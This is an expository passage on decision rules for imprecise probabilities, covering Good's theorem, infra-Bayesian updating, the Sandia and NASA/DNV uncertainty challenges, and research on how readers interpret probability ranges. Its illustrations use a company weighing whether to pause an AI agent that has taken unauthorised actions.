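Under minimax regret, the manager asks how much worse each option could be than the best option under the same prior. Running loses 0.67 more than pausing if the probability is 0.083, and pausing loses 0.4 more than running if it is 0.030. The manager again pauses, because pausing has the smaller maximum regret.

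The manager could also take a weighted average of the two ends of the interval. With equal weights, the average is 0.057, which favours pausing. This rule favours pausing whenever the weight on the upper end is more than 0.375.

E-admissibility, which Levi defended, keeps every option that is best under at least one prior in the set. Maximality, which Walley preferred, removes an option only if some other option is better under every prior. Here both rules keep the options of running and pausing. The two rules always agree when there are only two options, as Troffaes (2018) notes in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*.

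| Rule | 1 event in 20 (0.030 to 0.083) | No events in 20 (0.004 to 0.067) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case expected loss | Pause | Pause |
| Minimax regret | Pause | Run |
| Average of the two ends, equal weights | Pause | Run |
| E-admissibility | Both open | Both open |
| Maximality | Both open | Both open |

### What each rule assumes

The worst-case rule treats the decision as a game against an opponent who picks the most damaging prior in the set. This suits a manager who must defend the decision to the most pessimistic engineer, but it gives the other engineers no influence. If the interval runs from 0 to 1, as it did under the lead engineer's single quantile after one event and one clean deployment, the manager would pause even at a cost of 19.

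This caution can also perpetuate itself. Even if every deployment is clean, the upper end of the company's interval falls below 0.05 only after 41 deployments. A manager who pauses deployments after 20 clean ones will never observe the 21 more needed to bring it below that level.

A manager who averages the two ends must choose the weights, because the evidence doesn't determine them. With equal weights, the manager acts exactly like someone whose single estimate is 0.057, so the interval affects the decision only through its midpoint. The same is true of minimax regret here, though less obviously. Running has a maximum regret of 20 times the upper end, minus 1, and pausing has a maximum regret of 1 minus 20 times the lower end. The first exceeds the second exactly when the midpoint is above 0.05.

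Minimax regret also makes the choice between two options depend on which other options are available. Suppose the company could run the agent without permission checks, which would save 0.8 per deployment but raise the loss from an unauthorised action to 35 (again invented). The expected loss would be 0.25 at the lower end of the interval and 2.12 at the upper end. The maximum regret would then be 0.75 for pausing, 0.67 for running normally and 1.12 for running without checks. Adding the third option makes the manager switch from pausing to running normally, even though the third option has the highest maximum regret. Running normally isn't the best of the three options under any prior in the set.

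E-admissibility and maximality avoid adding a preference that the evidence doesn't support, but the manager may need an answer today. Cutting the cost of pausing from 1 to 0.7 wouldn't help, because both options stay open for any cost between 0.6 and 1.67. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jon Williamson's objection that leaving options open in this way leads to paralysis, and replies that one reason for using sets was to represent such incomparable options. The reply is fair as an account of belief, but the agent will still either run or not, and if the rule doesn't decide which, the company's default probably will.

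With more than two options, E-admissibility and maximality can disagree. Troffaes considers six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. The worst-case rule selects a bet that pays 2.35 for certain, and maximality keeps it too. E-admissibility rejects it because, for each possible probability of heads, some other bet has a higher expected payoff. Another of the six bets pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Choosing the former with probability 0.2 and the latter with probability 0.8 gives an expected payoff of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands. This seems a good reason to prefer E-admissibility, at least for someone willing to randomise.

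Interval dominance, which compares only the intervals of expected payoffs, rules out even fewer options. It rejects a bet only when the bet's interval lies entirely below another's. Troffaes's list includes a bet that pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. A bet that pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails has a higher expected payoff at every probability in the range, but interval dominance doesn't reject the worse bet because it ignores the fact that the same probability applies to both.

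### Two bets in a row

When decisions come in sequence, permissive rules can let a person miss a sure gain. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of an example from Adam Elga, somebody offers two bets, one after the other, on a coin of completely unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Each bet's expected value could be anywhere between −10 and 15, so a permissive rule allows a person to refuse either one. But a person who refuses both gives up the guaranteed gain of 5 from accepting both.

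Elga concluded that beliefs should be precise because he thought every decision rule for imprecise beliefs would permit refusing both bets. He later acknowledged that some rules forbid it. For example, someone who judges options by their worst case and plans ahead accepts the first bet because she knows she will then want the second to offset a possible loss on the first. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend rules that permit but do not require refusing both bets.

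### Good's theorem

Thinking ahead causes a different problem when the next step is learning. In 1967, I. J. Good proved that a person with a single prior who updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected value never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Bradley and Steele (2016) explain the idea behind his proof in *Can free evidence be bad?* Without looking, the person has to pick one option for every possible result, and gets that option's average value. Looking first lets them pick the best option for each result, so the average value they expect can't be lower.

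In one example, one urn contains only black marbles and another only white ones. A fair coin decides which urn a marble comes from, and a bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The bet has an expected value of 1 for somebody who doesn't know which urn the coin selected. Somebody who finds out first can decline the bet when the coin selects the white urn, which raises the expected value to 1.5.

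The theorem fails for some people who use sets of priors. The two-toss case, where nobody knows how the second toss depends on the first, shows why. Suppose a bet costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the second toss lands heads. Before either toss, every prior gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the bet's expected value is 0.1, and someone who judges bets by their lowest expected value accepts it. After she sees the first toss, the probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1 across the set, and the bet's expected value ranges from −0.4 to 0.6, so she declines it whichever way the first toss landed. If she can foresee this, she will pay any amount below 0.1 not to see the first toss.

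No prior in the set supports her judgment. Under the prior where the tosses always match, the best plan is to look and then bet only after heads, which is worth 0.3. Under the prior where they always differ, the best plan is to look and bet only after tails, which is also worth 0.3. Under independence, looking makes no difference, and the bet is worth 0.1 either way. Looking is therefore worth at least 0.1 under every prior in the set, as long as the same prior is used for the choice afterwards. But the worst-case chooser declines after heads because of one prior and after tails because of another, while Good's proof assumes that the same prior is used to value the evidence and to make the later choice.

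The loss can be much larger than 0.1. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) considers guessing whether an event will occur, given an observation whose relation to the event is unknown. If the event has a probability of 0.95, someone who ignores the observation can guess that the event will occur and be wrong 5 per cent of the time. Someone who updates on the observation has an interval from 0 to 1 for the event's probability. Under the worst-case rule, they then guess at random and are wrong half the time.

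### When the opponent moves

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain the change of mind by imagining a bookie who chooses the prior. If the bookie has to choose before the first toss, the bettor can guarantee an expected gain of 0.1 by always betting. If he can choose after seeing the first toss, he can always pick a relation between the tosses that makes the second land tails, so she should decline. She changes her mind because she plans as if the bookie had to choose before the first toss, then decides as if he could choose after seeing it.

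This suggests asking which game is closer to the real situation. If two of the company's agents share an unknown software fault, the relation between their failures was fixed before anyone looked at a log, and reading the first log doesn't change it. An attacker who can read the first agent's log before deciding what to do to the second is more like the bookie who moves late.

Grünwald and Halpern also show when the two games call for the same choices. They use a condition called rectangularity, due in its general form to the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. Take any probability that the set allows for the first result, and combine it with any conditional probabilities that the set allows after each result. If every such combination is already in the set, then a plan made by applying the worst-case rule after each result is also a best plan beforehand. (Their proof covers finitely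 many outcomes and options.)

The two-toss set fails this condition. It contains a prior under which heads is impossible after heads, and another under which heads is impossible after tails, but no prior with both features, because the second toss would then never land heads. Adding all the missing combinations would remove the inconsistency, but it would also widen the initial probability of heads on the second toss to the whole range from 0 to 1, discarding the one thing the bettor knew about that toss. She would then refuse the bet from the start.

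### Three ways to respond

One response is to choose a complete plan before looking and then keep to it. The bettor who doesn't look can bet or not bet. Looking adds two more plans, betting only after heads and betting only after tails. Before she looks, always betting has a worst-case value of 0.1, never betting has 0, and each of the new plans has −0.2. Always betting is still the best plan, so looking doesn't lower the worst-case value she can get. Ye defends a general principle of this kind in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*. More evidence always makes more plans available, so a person who is certain to follow the plan that was best beforehand should never prefer less evidence.

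After the first toss, the bettor has to place a bet that she would decline if she applied her own rule to her new beliefs. A company can deal with this difficulty better than a person can. For instance, before anyone opens the logs, it can write down which records will trigger a pause. But it has to foresee the possible records, so the plan is a poor guide to an incident that nobody imagined.

Another response is to accept that indeterminate beliefs sometimes lead to losses. But Bradley and Steele doubt that paying to avoid evidence could be worthwhile, so they blame the worst-case rule and recommend a more permissive one, under which an option is unacceptable only if another is clearly better. After the first toss, the bettor may then either bet or decline. They prove that their rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes allows this, and argue from earlier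 results that no other rule for imprecise beliefs does better in this respect. This guarantee is weaker than Good's, because someone who follows the rule may still pay not to look, or look and then decline a bet that was worth 0.1.

The remaining response is to change the updating rule. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* compares the generalized Bayes rule with Dempster's rule and the geometric rule, but neither alternative helps in the two-toss case. Each outcome of the first toss has a probability of exactly 1/2 under every prior, so both rules give the same interval from 0 to 1 as the generalized Bayes rule, and avoiding the problem takes a bigger change.

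### Infra-Bayesian updating

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop in 2020 for research on AI alignment, makes such a change. It keeps the worst-case rule but attaches an extra number to each prior. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write each member of the set as a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and b is an offset. The value of a payoff f is

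λ · E[f] + b,

where E is the expected value under μ. The set's value for f is the lowest value that any pair gives.

Like ordinary conditioning, the infra-Bayesian rule removes from μ the outcomes that the observation has ruled out, but it first adds to b the payoff that the person expected from them. It then rescales every member of the set in the same way, so that a payoff of 0 still has value 0 and a payoff of 1 has value 1. This rescaling doesn't affect which option is best.

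To apply this to the two tosses, suppose the bettor starts with 0.4. She keeps the 0.4 if she declines and ends up with 1 or 0 if she bets. She plans to bet whatever happens. Let q again be the probability that both tosses land heads, which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Now suppose the first toss lands heads.

Under the part of each prior that remains, betting is worth q, because she wins only if both tosses land heads, and declining is worth 0.2, which is 0.4 times the probability that the first toss lands heads. Without an offset, betting is worth 0 in the worst case, so she declines. The offset is what she expected from betting after tails, 1/2 − q.

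| Choice after heads | Value without the offset | Value with the offset | Worst case with the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | q | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Decline | 0.2 | 0.7 − q | 0.2 |

With the offset, she bets. A prior that makes heads unlikely now would have made it likely if the first toss had landed tails, and the offset keeps that in the calculation. The last column also equals the value of each complete plan before the first toss, so her later choice agrees with her earlier one.

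The offset depends on what she planned to do after tails. If she had planned to decline, the offset would be 0.2 under every prior. Betting after heads would then have a worst case of 0.2 and declining would be worth 0.4, so she would decline. The update therefore preserves a good plan, but she still has to find that plan by comparing complete plans at the start. The update also makes her choice depend on a result she knows didn't occur, which critics of the first response will probably dislike just as much.

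### The 2026 experiments

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working reinforcement learning agent of this kind, for simple problems with finitely many outcomes. To check it, they gave it a set with only one member, and its choices exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent in four test problems.

Aryal and colleagues then gave the infra-Bayesian agent two slot-machine arms whose chances of paying 1 could change before every pull, by an unknown process. The first arm's chance stayed between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. They compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain that each arm's chance was at a particular end of its range. Some of these agents pulled the first arm and risked averaging only 0.3. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian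 agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm, so this experiment shows only that a badly chosen prior can do worse.

Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave an open box containing $1. The agent followed the best policy, taking only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55. It had nothing to learn, because it knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start.

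The most informative experiment also had two arms, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm occasionally lost 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned none and planned for the worse kind of world, but it did assign ordinary probabilities to which arm paid better. Regret here is how much less an agent earns on average than the best policy for the true world.

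| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a very wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, its median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to 99 such pulls. The agent learned which arm gave more reward and then avoided that arm.

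The wrong prior also had to give risky worlds a very low probability to do this much damage. A regret of 9.6 matches one pull of the trapped arm if each pull has a 0.01 chance of losing 1,000. In that case, a Bayesian agent that had identified the arm with the higher usual reward would avoid that arm as long as the agent gave risky worlds a probability above 0.04. A moderately cautious single prior would therefore have prevented most of the damage, with the same regret in safe worlds.

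None of these experiments let an agent choose whether to look at evidence before acting, as it can in the two-toss case. Aryal and colleagues restricted their agent to problems without changing states and list multi-step decisions as future work.

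## The Sandia challenge problems: interval, evidence-theory and Bayesian answers compared

Most comparisons of these methods come from people who favour one of them. In August 2002, Sandia National Laboratories, a United States nuclear weapons laboratory, invited advocates of rival methods to a workshop in Albuquerque and gave them all the same problems. Sandia's engineers assess reactors, waste stores and weapons with large computer models, and they rarely know every input. *Challenge problems* (Oberkampf, Helton and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes random variation, or aleatory uncertainty, from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance about something with a fixed value. Using a probability distribution for random variation is uncontroversial when data are plentiful. The workshop dealt with epistemic uncertainty and mixtures of the two.

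*Summary from the epistemic uncertainty workshop* (Ferson, Joslyn and colleagues, 2004) reports that the organisers of the challenge problems had found little agreement on how to represent ignorance or carry it through a calculation. If people with opposed views reached the same numerical answers to the problems, their disagreement would be purely philosophical; otherwise, analysts would have to decide which method to trust. A journal issue with 22 contributed papers followed, but only three groups answered every problem.

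### One formula and two ranges

Participants received a simple formula and a model of an oscillator. The formula is

y = (a + b)^a,

and it came in six versions with different information about a and b. In the first version, a lies between 0.1 and 1, b lies between 0 and 1, and nobody knows anything else.

Since y rises with b, it is lowest at b = 0, where y = a^a. This is smallest when a is 1/e, or about 0.368, which gives 0.692. The highest value is 2, at a = b = 1. Interval analysis therefore gives a range of 0.692 to 2, and most of the participants who answered this version agreed.

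Even this small problem has traps.

| Calculation | Range of y |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.692 to 2 |
| Treating the two a's as separate quantities | 0.1 to 2 |
| Trying only the ends of each range | 0.794 to 2 |
| Random sampling | 0.70 to 1.98 |

The 0.1 comes from using a = 0.1 inside the brackets and a = 1 as the exponent, which is impossible because they are the same a. Some methods that replace each input with a short list of values and probabilities make the opposite mistake, understating the spread of the answer, if they treat the two a's as separate. Ordinary simulation avoids both errors by using each sampled value of a in both places, but they can recur when separate teams simulate different parts of a system.

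Two papers checked only the endpoints of the ranges and missed the minimum at 0.368. Oberkampf, Helton and Johnson obtained the sampled range in *An exploration of alternative approaches to the representation of uncertainty*. A sample almost never includes the most extreme values, which matters if the system fails at y = 2.

### What a uniform distribution adds

An analyst who wants a distribution for y might assume that a and b are independent and uniformly distributed over their ranges. The expected value of y is then 1.08, and 90 per cent of the probability lies between 0.77 and 1.59. y still ranges from 0.692 to 2, but values near 2 now look very unlikely.

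| Assumption | Probability that y is below 1 | Probability that y is above 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges only | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Both uniform, independent | 0.45 | 0.010 |
| Same, but a uniform on a logarithmic scale | 0.61 | 0.004 |
| Both uniform, rising together | 0.47 | 0.068 |

The analyst has no data in any row. Helton, Johnson and colleagues (2006), in *A Sampling-Based Computational Strategy for the Representation of Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that a uniform distribution gives a quantity a probability of exactly one half of lying in the lower half of its range. Someone who knows only the range hasn't claimed that. Assuming independence also has a large effect, because y is above 1.8 only when both inputs are high. If the inputs rise together, y is nearly seven times as likely to be above 1.8.

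Assuming a uniform distribution does no harm if the system fails only above y = 2.5, because y can't exceed 2.5 anywhere in these ranges. If the threshold is 1.8, the ranges show only that failure is possible, but the uniform distribution gives it a 1 per cent chance.

### When the sources disagree

In the second version, four equally credible sources each give a range for b. In one case the ranges are nested: 0.6 to 0.8, 0.4 to 0.85, 0.2 to 0.9, and 0 to 1. In another, they conflict: 0.6 to 0.8, 0.5 to 0.7, 0.1 to 0.4, and 0 to 1. The third version has several sources for a as well.

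Most participants averaged the sources. In evidence theory, this means giving each range a mass of 1/4 and passing the range through the formula. With the nested ranges, the largest possible values of y are 1.8, 1.85, 1.9 and 2. Three of the four exceed 1.8, so the Plausibility that y is above 1.8 is 0.75. The Belief is 0.

De Cooman and Troffaes instead assumed that every source was correct, so b had to lie in all four ranges. For the nested sources, this restricts b to the range 0.6 to 0.8, and y can't exceed 1.8. The conflicting sources have no value in common, so de Cooman and Troffaes used every value that at least one source allowed, which is 0 to 1. The upper probability that y exceeds 1.8 is then 1, whereas averaging gives 0.25.

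The next table gives bounds on the expected value of y from three of the submissions that Ferson and colleagues compare. Ferson and Hajagos averaged the sources, while Kozine and Utkin added their own credibility weights.

| Information | Ferson and Hajagos | De Cooman and Troffaes | Kozine and Utkin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range for each input | 0.69 to 2 | 0.69 to 2 | 0.69 to 2 |
| Nested sources for b | 0.84 to 1.89 | 0.96 to 1.80 | 0.93 to 1.84 |
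| Conflicting sources for b | 0.83 to 1.73 | 0.69 to 2 | 0.93 to 1.52 |
| Conflicting sources for both | 0.95 to 1.25 | 0.69 to 2 | 1.19 to 1.24 |
| b log-normal with uncertain parameters | 0.99 to 4.42 | 1.01 to 4.08 | 0.86 to 1.11 |
| b log-normal with known parameters | 1.05 to 2.89 | 1.06 to 2.87 | 1.02 to 2.78 |

When the sources for b conflict, averaging gives a narrower interval than when they are nested, while de Cooman and Troffaes's intersection method gives a much wider one. Averaging the bounds accounts for the width of each source's range but ignores whether the ranges overlap, so two confident experts who contradict each other can produce an expected value that looks precise. With intersection, one overconfident source can determine the answer until another contradicts it, and then the interval suddenly becomes very wide. The organisers said only that the sources were equally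 credible, which doesn't settle which method to use.

Many participants reported distributions of y instead of expected values, and these distributions agreed far better, often to two or three decimal places. But nearly all of these participants had averaged the sources, so the agreement mostly reflects a shared convention. Ferson and colleagues also acknowledge that people who chose to attend may have been unusually likely to agree.

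### Probability boxes and the meaning of independence

In the last version, a still has only a range, but b is log-normal, and its logarithm has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Each value of a then gives a different distribution for y. If a = 1, y exceeds 2 whenever b exceeds 1, which has a probability of 0.84. If a = 0.1, b would have to exceed 1,000, so the probability is practically 0. The probability that y exceeds 2 therefore lies between 0 and 0.84. Repeating this for every threshold gives a curve for the lower probability and another for the upper, which together are called a probability box.

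A probability box is convenient to draw, but it doesn't show which distributions between its two curves are possible. Oberkampf, Helton and Johnson instead plotted many separate distributions, each for particular values of the unknown quantities.

In the last two rows of the table, each input has a single source, so averaging can't explain why the submissions differ. Ferson and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including numerical error, cutting off the tails of distributions and different definitions of independence. As in the discussion of dilation, strong independence means that the inputs are independent under every distribution in the set, while epistemic independence requires only that each input be irrelevant to the other. In evidence theory, random-set independence means multiplying the masses. In the published problem, knowing one input implies nothing about the other,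 which is closest to epistemic independence, but some participants used strong or random-set independence.

Different definitions of independence should give nested intervals, but the submitted intervals often aren't nested. Ferson and colleagues left the cause open. However, the choice of definition can't explain the differences between the upper ends. Whatever b is, y is largest when a = 1, where it equals 1 + b, so the highest expected value of y is 1 plus the highest expected value of b, however the two inputs are related.

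When the parameters of b are uncertain, the mean of its logarithm can be as high as 1 and the standard deviation as high as 0.5. The highest expected value of y is then 1 + e^1.125, or 4.08. With known parameters it is 1 + e^0.625, or 2.87. De Cooman and Troffaes get both values exactly right, and Ferson and Hajagos are slightly too high, which is safer than being too low. Kozine and Utkin's 1.11 can't be right for the published inputs, because with a = 1 and a log-mean of 1, half of the values of y are above 3.7. At least some of the disagreement therefore came from error rather than from different philosophies of probability.

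### The oscillator

The second problem is a mass on a spring, with a damper, pushed by a force that varies regularly. Participants had to estimate how many times further the mass swings than a constant force of the same size would move it. With mass m, spring constant k, damping c and driving frequency ω, this magnification is

k/√[(k − mω²)² + (cω)²].

The mass has a known distribution, while the spring constant and frequency have distributions with uncertain limits. Three sources give non-overlapping values for the damping of 5 to 10, 15 to 20, and exactly 25. Participants also received a range for the strength of the force, which cancels out of the formula.

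Ferson and Hajagos put the expected magnification between 1.17 and 3.72. Oberkampf, Helton and Johnson used sampling and got a range of 1.44 to 2.86. Their 50 sampled distributions also suggested that a magnification above 4 was very unlikely, whereas other participants' bounds allowed it a probability of about 0.1. When they used closer to 1,000 distributions, their results covered the wider bounds. In a safety assessment, too small a sample is a more serious fault than an interval that is slightly too wide, because it can understate the risk.

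### The Bayesian reply

In *Probability is perfect, but we can't elicit it perfectly*, O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty, and that the information in the challenge problems doesn't resemble what experts can realistically give. They see the difficulty as elicitation, the process of getting a distribution from an expert by asking questions. Despite these objections, they tackled some of the problems using a Bayesian method that measures the imprecision in experts' statements.

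Many distributions fit the few quantiles or averages an expert gives. Conservative Bayesian inference handles this by reporting the worst case, while Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) treat the expert's distribution as a single unknown one, much as in Levi's black box reading.

Before the workshop, O'Hagan had written that he didn't believe anyone ever knows only that a parameter lies in an interval. Ferson and colleagues reply with examples. A component works at one inspection and has failed by the next. A laboratory reports only that a concentration is below its detection limit. A digital instrument reads 12.64, so the true value could be anything from 12.635 to 12.645.

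O'Hagan has a good point about the inspections, since an engineer who knows how the part wears would usually think some failure dates more likely than others. But someone can know more than an interval and still not know enough to give an exact distribution. The company's lead engineer, who gave only a single quantile, is between these two cases. A set of priors can represent the beliefs of both such an engineer and someone who knows only a range.

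Cooke (2004), in *The anatomy of the squizzel*, asks what the alternatives to probability mean in practice. A person's probabilities can be inferred from the bets they prefer, but Cooke could find no similar test for most of the newer measures. Some fuzzy logic rules, for example, set the degree of belief in "A and B" to the smaller of the two separate degrees. If Cooke gives 1/2 to an unknown correspondent being a man and 1/2 to their being a woman, he must also give 1/2 to their being both. This is a strong objection to those rules, but it doesn't apply to lower probability, which Walley defined through the prices a person would accept for bets.

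Cooke also reports that his group in Delft and its collaborators had never encountered anything like the "bizarre" challenge problems in over 10,000 elicitations. His group checks its experts by asking them questions with known answers. The Sandia organisers had no comparable check on the methods, because the inputs they published did not describe a real system.

### Problems with data

The Sandia problems test methods for propagating uncertainty about inputs through a model. They contain no observations, and the organisers told participants not to assume that new measurements might become available. The results therefore provide no evidence about how well the generalized Bayes rule learns, how often dilation occurs or whether an interval should widen after a surprise.

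A later collection, *Challenge problems for uncertainty assessments from sparse information*, does require inference. Its first problem is to infer the probability of an event that did not occur in any of six observations. For the probability that it occurs at the next observation, a flat prior gives 0.125, Walley's model with s = 2 gives 0 to 0.25, and Coolen and Augustin's method gives 0 to 0.167.

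NASA's Langley Research Center also provided data in an engineering challenge it began in 2013. *The NASA Langley UQ Challenge* (Crespo, 2016) reports that NASA invited more than 100 experts in uncertainty quantification and that eleven groups accepted. The groups received 25 observations of one output, then another 25 to check their results. *A Bayesian Model Updating Framework for Systems Under Hybrid Uncertainties* (2026) combines all 50 to test a newer updating method.

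A more ambitious challenge took place in 2025 for the European safety and reliability conference in Stavanger. NASA and DNV, a Norwegian company that assesses industrial risk, announced it together (NASA and DNV, 2024) because both work on safety-critical systems for which data are very sparse or too expensive to collect. Each team received a computer model that it could run freely, and could also observe a "real system", which was itself a simulation. The model had two inputs that varied randomly, three that were fixed but unknown, and three that the team controlled. Each team chose ten control settings and received 100 observations of the real system at each one.

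In *The NASA and DNV Challenge on Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Agrell, Crespo and colleagues (2025) asked teams for a distribution for the random inputs and a set that should contain the true values of the fixed ones. Teams then had to find the control settings with the best worst-case performance across that set, and those with the lowest worst-case probability of failure.

Manque, Fritsch and colleagues (2025) calibrated the model in two ways in *Taking on the NASA and DNV Challenge 2025*. They first searched for the input distributions whose simulated outputs best matched the data. They then started again with a uniform prior on the three fixed unknowns and updated it on one dataset after another. The search gave much narrower results. Its 95 per cent intervals for the second and third unknowns were 0.618 to 0.643 and 0.465 to 0.495, but the Bayesian method's best estimates, 0.608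 and 0.423, fell outside them. The search's intervals therefore didn't account for uncertainty about the choice of method.

Manque and colleagues used the wider set to choose a design. Under the settings with the best worst-case performance, the probability of failure ranged from 0.00000015 to 0.00074. The settings chosen for reliability cut the upper end more than 50-fold, to 0.000014, while worst-case performance fell by only about 4 per cent. Although the range spanned several orders of magnitude, there was still a fairly clear reason to prefer one design. But the team estimated the upper ends from only 100 sampled values of the unknowns, so the real worst cases could be higher.

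Neither calibration updated a set of priors. The first was an optimisation, as was the calibration in *Adaptive Gaussian Process-Based strategies for Solving the NASA-DNV UQ Challenge 2025*, by Demange-Chryst, Bartoli and colleagues. The second calibration updated a single prior, so its set of plausible values is closer to a credible region than to the range of answers that different priors would give.

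The organisers appear to have ranked about 40 teams, but neither their problem statement nor their instructions include a scoring rule. They had what they needed to score the teams fairly, since they knew the true values and had asked each team for 1,000 points from its set. They could check whether each set contained the truth and how large it was. Size matters because a team could always include the truth by submitting the entire range.

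## How people read probability ranges

The company's analyst can compute an interval correctly and still mislead the manager who reads it. Suppose the analyst reports that the probability of an unauthorised action in the next deployment is "between 0.5 and 5 per cent". The analyst got this range by updating a set of priors, but the manager could easily take it for a credible interval or the spread of the experts' guesses. Psychologists have run many experiments on how people read numerical ranges, but most used confidence intervals or forecasts, so the results apply to sets of priors only by analogy.

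### What readers think lies inside a range

The set of priors behind the company's range doesn't rank the values inside it, but readers tend to supply a ranking of their own.

Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, ran three studies of how people picture the distribution behind a range. Most saw it as either flat, with every value equally likely, or roughly bell-shaped. A minority thought values near the ends were most likely. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019), in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, put this minority at 8 to 12 per cent, depending on the risk described. People who were good with numbers saw a bell shape more often, as did people who also received a best estimate. Perceptions were similar for ranges of probabilities and ranges of outcomes, such as temperatures, which gives some reason to apply experiments on outcomes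 to the company's report.

These readings lead to different plans. A manager who pictures a bell curve over 0.5 to 5 per cent will expect about 2.75 unauthorised actions in the next 100 deployments. One who looks only at the upper end will expect 5, and one who looks only at the lower end will expect 0.5. The set of priors gives no reason to prefer the middle figure.

Telling people the shape of a probability distribution may not be enough to make them report it accurately. *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation* (Crosetto, Filippin et al., 2020) describes an experiment in which people bid in an auction against a machine. They knew that the machine chose its bid at random from a given range, with every value equally likely. The experimenters then rewarded them for stating accurate beliefs about that bid. In all seven versions of the experiment, most people still reported a peak somewhere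 inside the range.

Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, tested 200 psychology students with rainfall forecasts for invented towns. One forecast gave a 95 per cent chance that the year's total would be within 12 inches of the average. The students then estimated the chance that it would be within 6 inches, which is about 68 per cent for a bell curve and 48 per cent for a flat distribution. More students inferred a flat distribution, or a bell curve that was too wide, from 95 per cent intervals than from intervals of about 75 per cent.

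Rinne and Mazzocco asked students for intuitive answers within 15 to 20 seconds. The more numerate students were more accurate overall but also more likely to infer a flat distribution, the reverse of what Dieckmann and colleagues found. A student in a hurry might reason that half the width of the range means half the probability, which is correct only for a flat distribution.

Other people focus on the ends of the range. Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic described a chemical in drinking water whose most likely cancer risk was 1 in a million, although the true risk could be anywhere from 0 to 10 in a million. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) reports that about half of the respondents thought the highest number was the correct one. Hart and colleagues give a lower figure from Johnson and Slovic's work, saying that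 22 per cent focused on the highest value. These respondents were apparently treating the worst case as the best estimate, although looking at the upper end makes sense when planning for the worst case.

People's motives also affect how they read a range. Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing What You Want to See*, found that people's worldviews changed the distribution they saw behind an ambiguous range. On global warming, for instance, they saw one that suited their existing beliefs. Differences in numeracy and reasoning ability didn't explain the effect, but it was weaker when the correct interpretation was clear. A manager eager to launch the agent might therefore read "0.5 to 5 per cent" as "probably about 1". The analyst can't correct this by supplying the true distribution, because a set of priors doesn't specify one.

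### Worry about unknown probabilities

Many people prefer a known chance to an unknown one, which psychologists call ambiguity aversion. With Ellsberg's urn, for example, many would rather bet on red, when they know the proportion of red balls, than on black, when they don't know the proportion of black ones. Ambiguity aversion suggests that a risk could seem worse when given as a range than as the single number in the middle of that range.

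Paul Han and colleagues tested how people react to cancer risks given as ranges, in work that van der Bles and colleagues review. In focus groups, 48 American adults considered a colon cancer risk of 9 per cent or "somewhere between 5% and 13%". The range worried most of them more, but others were indifferent or less worried. In a later experiment, a range written as text increased worry, but a range on a bar graph reduced it. A further experiment found no significant difference between text alone and text with a graph. Optimistic people worried less when they saw a range.

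Han's experiments are unusually close to the company's problem because they also use a range for the probability of a single event. But people reading about their own cancer risk may react differently from a manager reading about software. The upper end of Han's range was also only 2.6 times the lower end, compared with 10 times for the company's range.

### Trust in the number and its source

Experts often worry that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people in total, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*.

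In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from a "minimum" of 1,413,000 to a "maximum" of 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Only the drop with the sentence was statistically significant.

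The next table combines the four online experiments. Each effect is the difference from a group that saw no uncertainty, divided by the standard deviation. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Range with an estimate | Sentence about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

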